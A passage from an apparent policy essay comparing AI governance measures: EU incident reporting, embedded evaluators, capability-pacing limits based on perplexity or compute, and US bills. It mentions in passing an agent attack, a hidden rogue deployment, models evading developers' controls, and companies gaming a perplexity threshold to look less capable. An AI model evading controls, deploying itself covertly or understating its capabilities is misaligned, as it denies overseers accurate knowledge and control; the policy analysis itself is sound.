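Europe has the more demanding rules. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to send an initial report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, or two days if critical infrastructure was seriously disrupted. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused. California's SB 53 is also in force, but OpenAI did not have to report the July attack because the law's threshold for harm is high. *Building standards for the next phase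 of AI*, a September proposal from OpenAI, calls for common reporting rules across countries, which do not exist yet.

Liability costs little if the danger is distant, because a company whose agents harm nobody owes no damages. It would work best if accidents were frequent and moderately expensive, which is roughly what Kapoor and Narayanan expect. It would do much less to prevent a takeover next year, since lawsuits take years and a company cannot compensate people for permanently losing power.

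### Evaluators inside the companies

The first of Amodei's three steps is for each frontier company to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Anthropic has committed to this without waiting for competitors. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to bring in several organisations. It also published figures on how much of its AI research AI performs, how well it oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power.

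This is worth doing on most timelines, because it costs far less than slowing down and would give the public better evidence about whether slowing down is necessary. It would also make it harder for a company to ignore warnings like those at OpenAI in May and June.

Access has limits, though. Anthropic said it had redacted information that could help other developers move faster, but it let METR disclose that there were redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted evidence. The concern is reasonable, but the most important evidence about dangerous progress may therefore also be the hardest to publish. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Those supervisors have legal authority, while an evaluator who is there by invitation can mostly only report problems.

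The United States government has secured a weaker commitment. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by the end of January. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

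### Limits on the pace of progress

The value of slowing AI down depends much more on the date. An extra year would be extremely valuable if a dangerous swarm is a year away, but if the danger is fifty years away, a delay now would mostly postpone the benefits, which Amodei himself thinks could include curing most major diseases within five to ten years.

His second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress. He says some forms of this would be legally difficult and need government support. Competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. His third step is for democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as possible, even though compliance would be hard to check. Companies have begun to discuss the second step in public, but neither step has produced a binding agreement.

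In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in his own *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits".

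A limit of this kind could appeal to people who disagree about dates, but only if its threshold measures the relevant risk. OpenAI suggests basing the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do. Someone who expects slow progress should expect companies to reach such a threshold late, so agreeing to it now would have few drawbacks for them.

OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

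perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the actual token at position i. If the model gave every correct token a probability of 1/8, its perplexity would be 8, the same as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the company's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that perplexity leaves out much of what makes models capable, because companies measure it before reinforcement learning. He also thought perplexity would be easy to game, and that a limit based on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

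Kaplan's objection is serious, because perplexity would be a poor measure of the persistence and cooperation that agents showed in the July attack. The score also depends on how a company divides text into tokens. If a model gives a word a probability of 1/64 as a single token, its perplexity on that word is 64. If the company splits the word into two tokens and the model gives each a probability of 1/8, the perplexity is 8, although the prediction is no better. Measuring per character would avoid this problem, but companies would still have an incentive to make their models look less capable than they were, the opposite of their incentive on an ordinary benchmark.

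Another approach is to limit the inputs to AI development. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want to restrict the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. The definition of that work must still apply if companies relabel their projects to avoid it. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, but that would also restrict safety research. Westover and Sheffield therefore exclude some safety and product work, though they would rather count too much than too little.

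### The bills in Congress

Three bills in the United States Congress would require some of these measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them on 4 December, when none had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in force.

| Bill | Who would test models | Other main powers | Limits on pace |
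|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding safety standards; liability for models' unintended actions against third parties | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval required before release | No |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards | No |

The SAFE AI Act has the broadest coverage. It would let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow or what companies put into developing models, and require a set level of human oversight. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, which neither an approval rule for public releases nor a customer's lawsuit would achieve. It would also require incident reporting, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*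 (2026). It is the only one of the three with a sponsor from each party, although only one Republican has backed it.

Anthropic had circulated a narrower draft in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that this could make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic then said it would revise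 the draft.

Requiring the risk to be imminent protects companies from officials who act on speculation, but it also rules out much of what the lead-time argument recommends. A hidden rogue deployment of the kind Cotra describes might pose no imminent risk until it was too established to remove easily.

The SAFE AI Act's emergency powers to halt models would start almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028, ten months after the end of Amodei's window for the botnet. At METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the tasks that AI can finish would become 32 times as long over those 18 months. Someone who expects the danger around 2040 can accept that delay, but if the danger comes in 2027, only the emergency powers would be in force in time.
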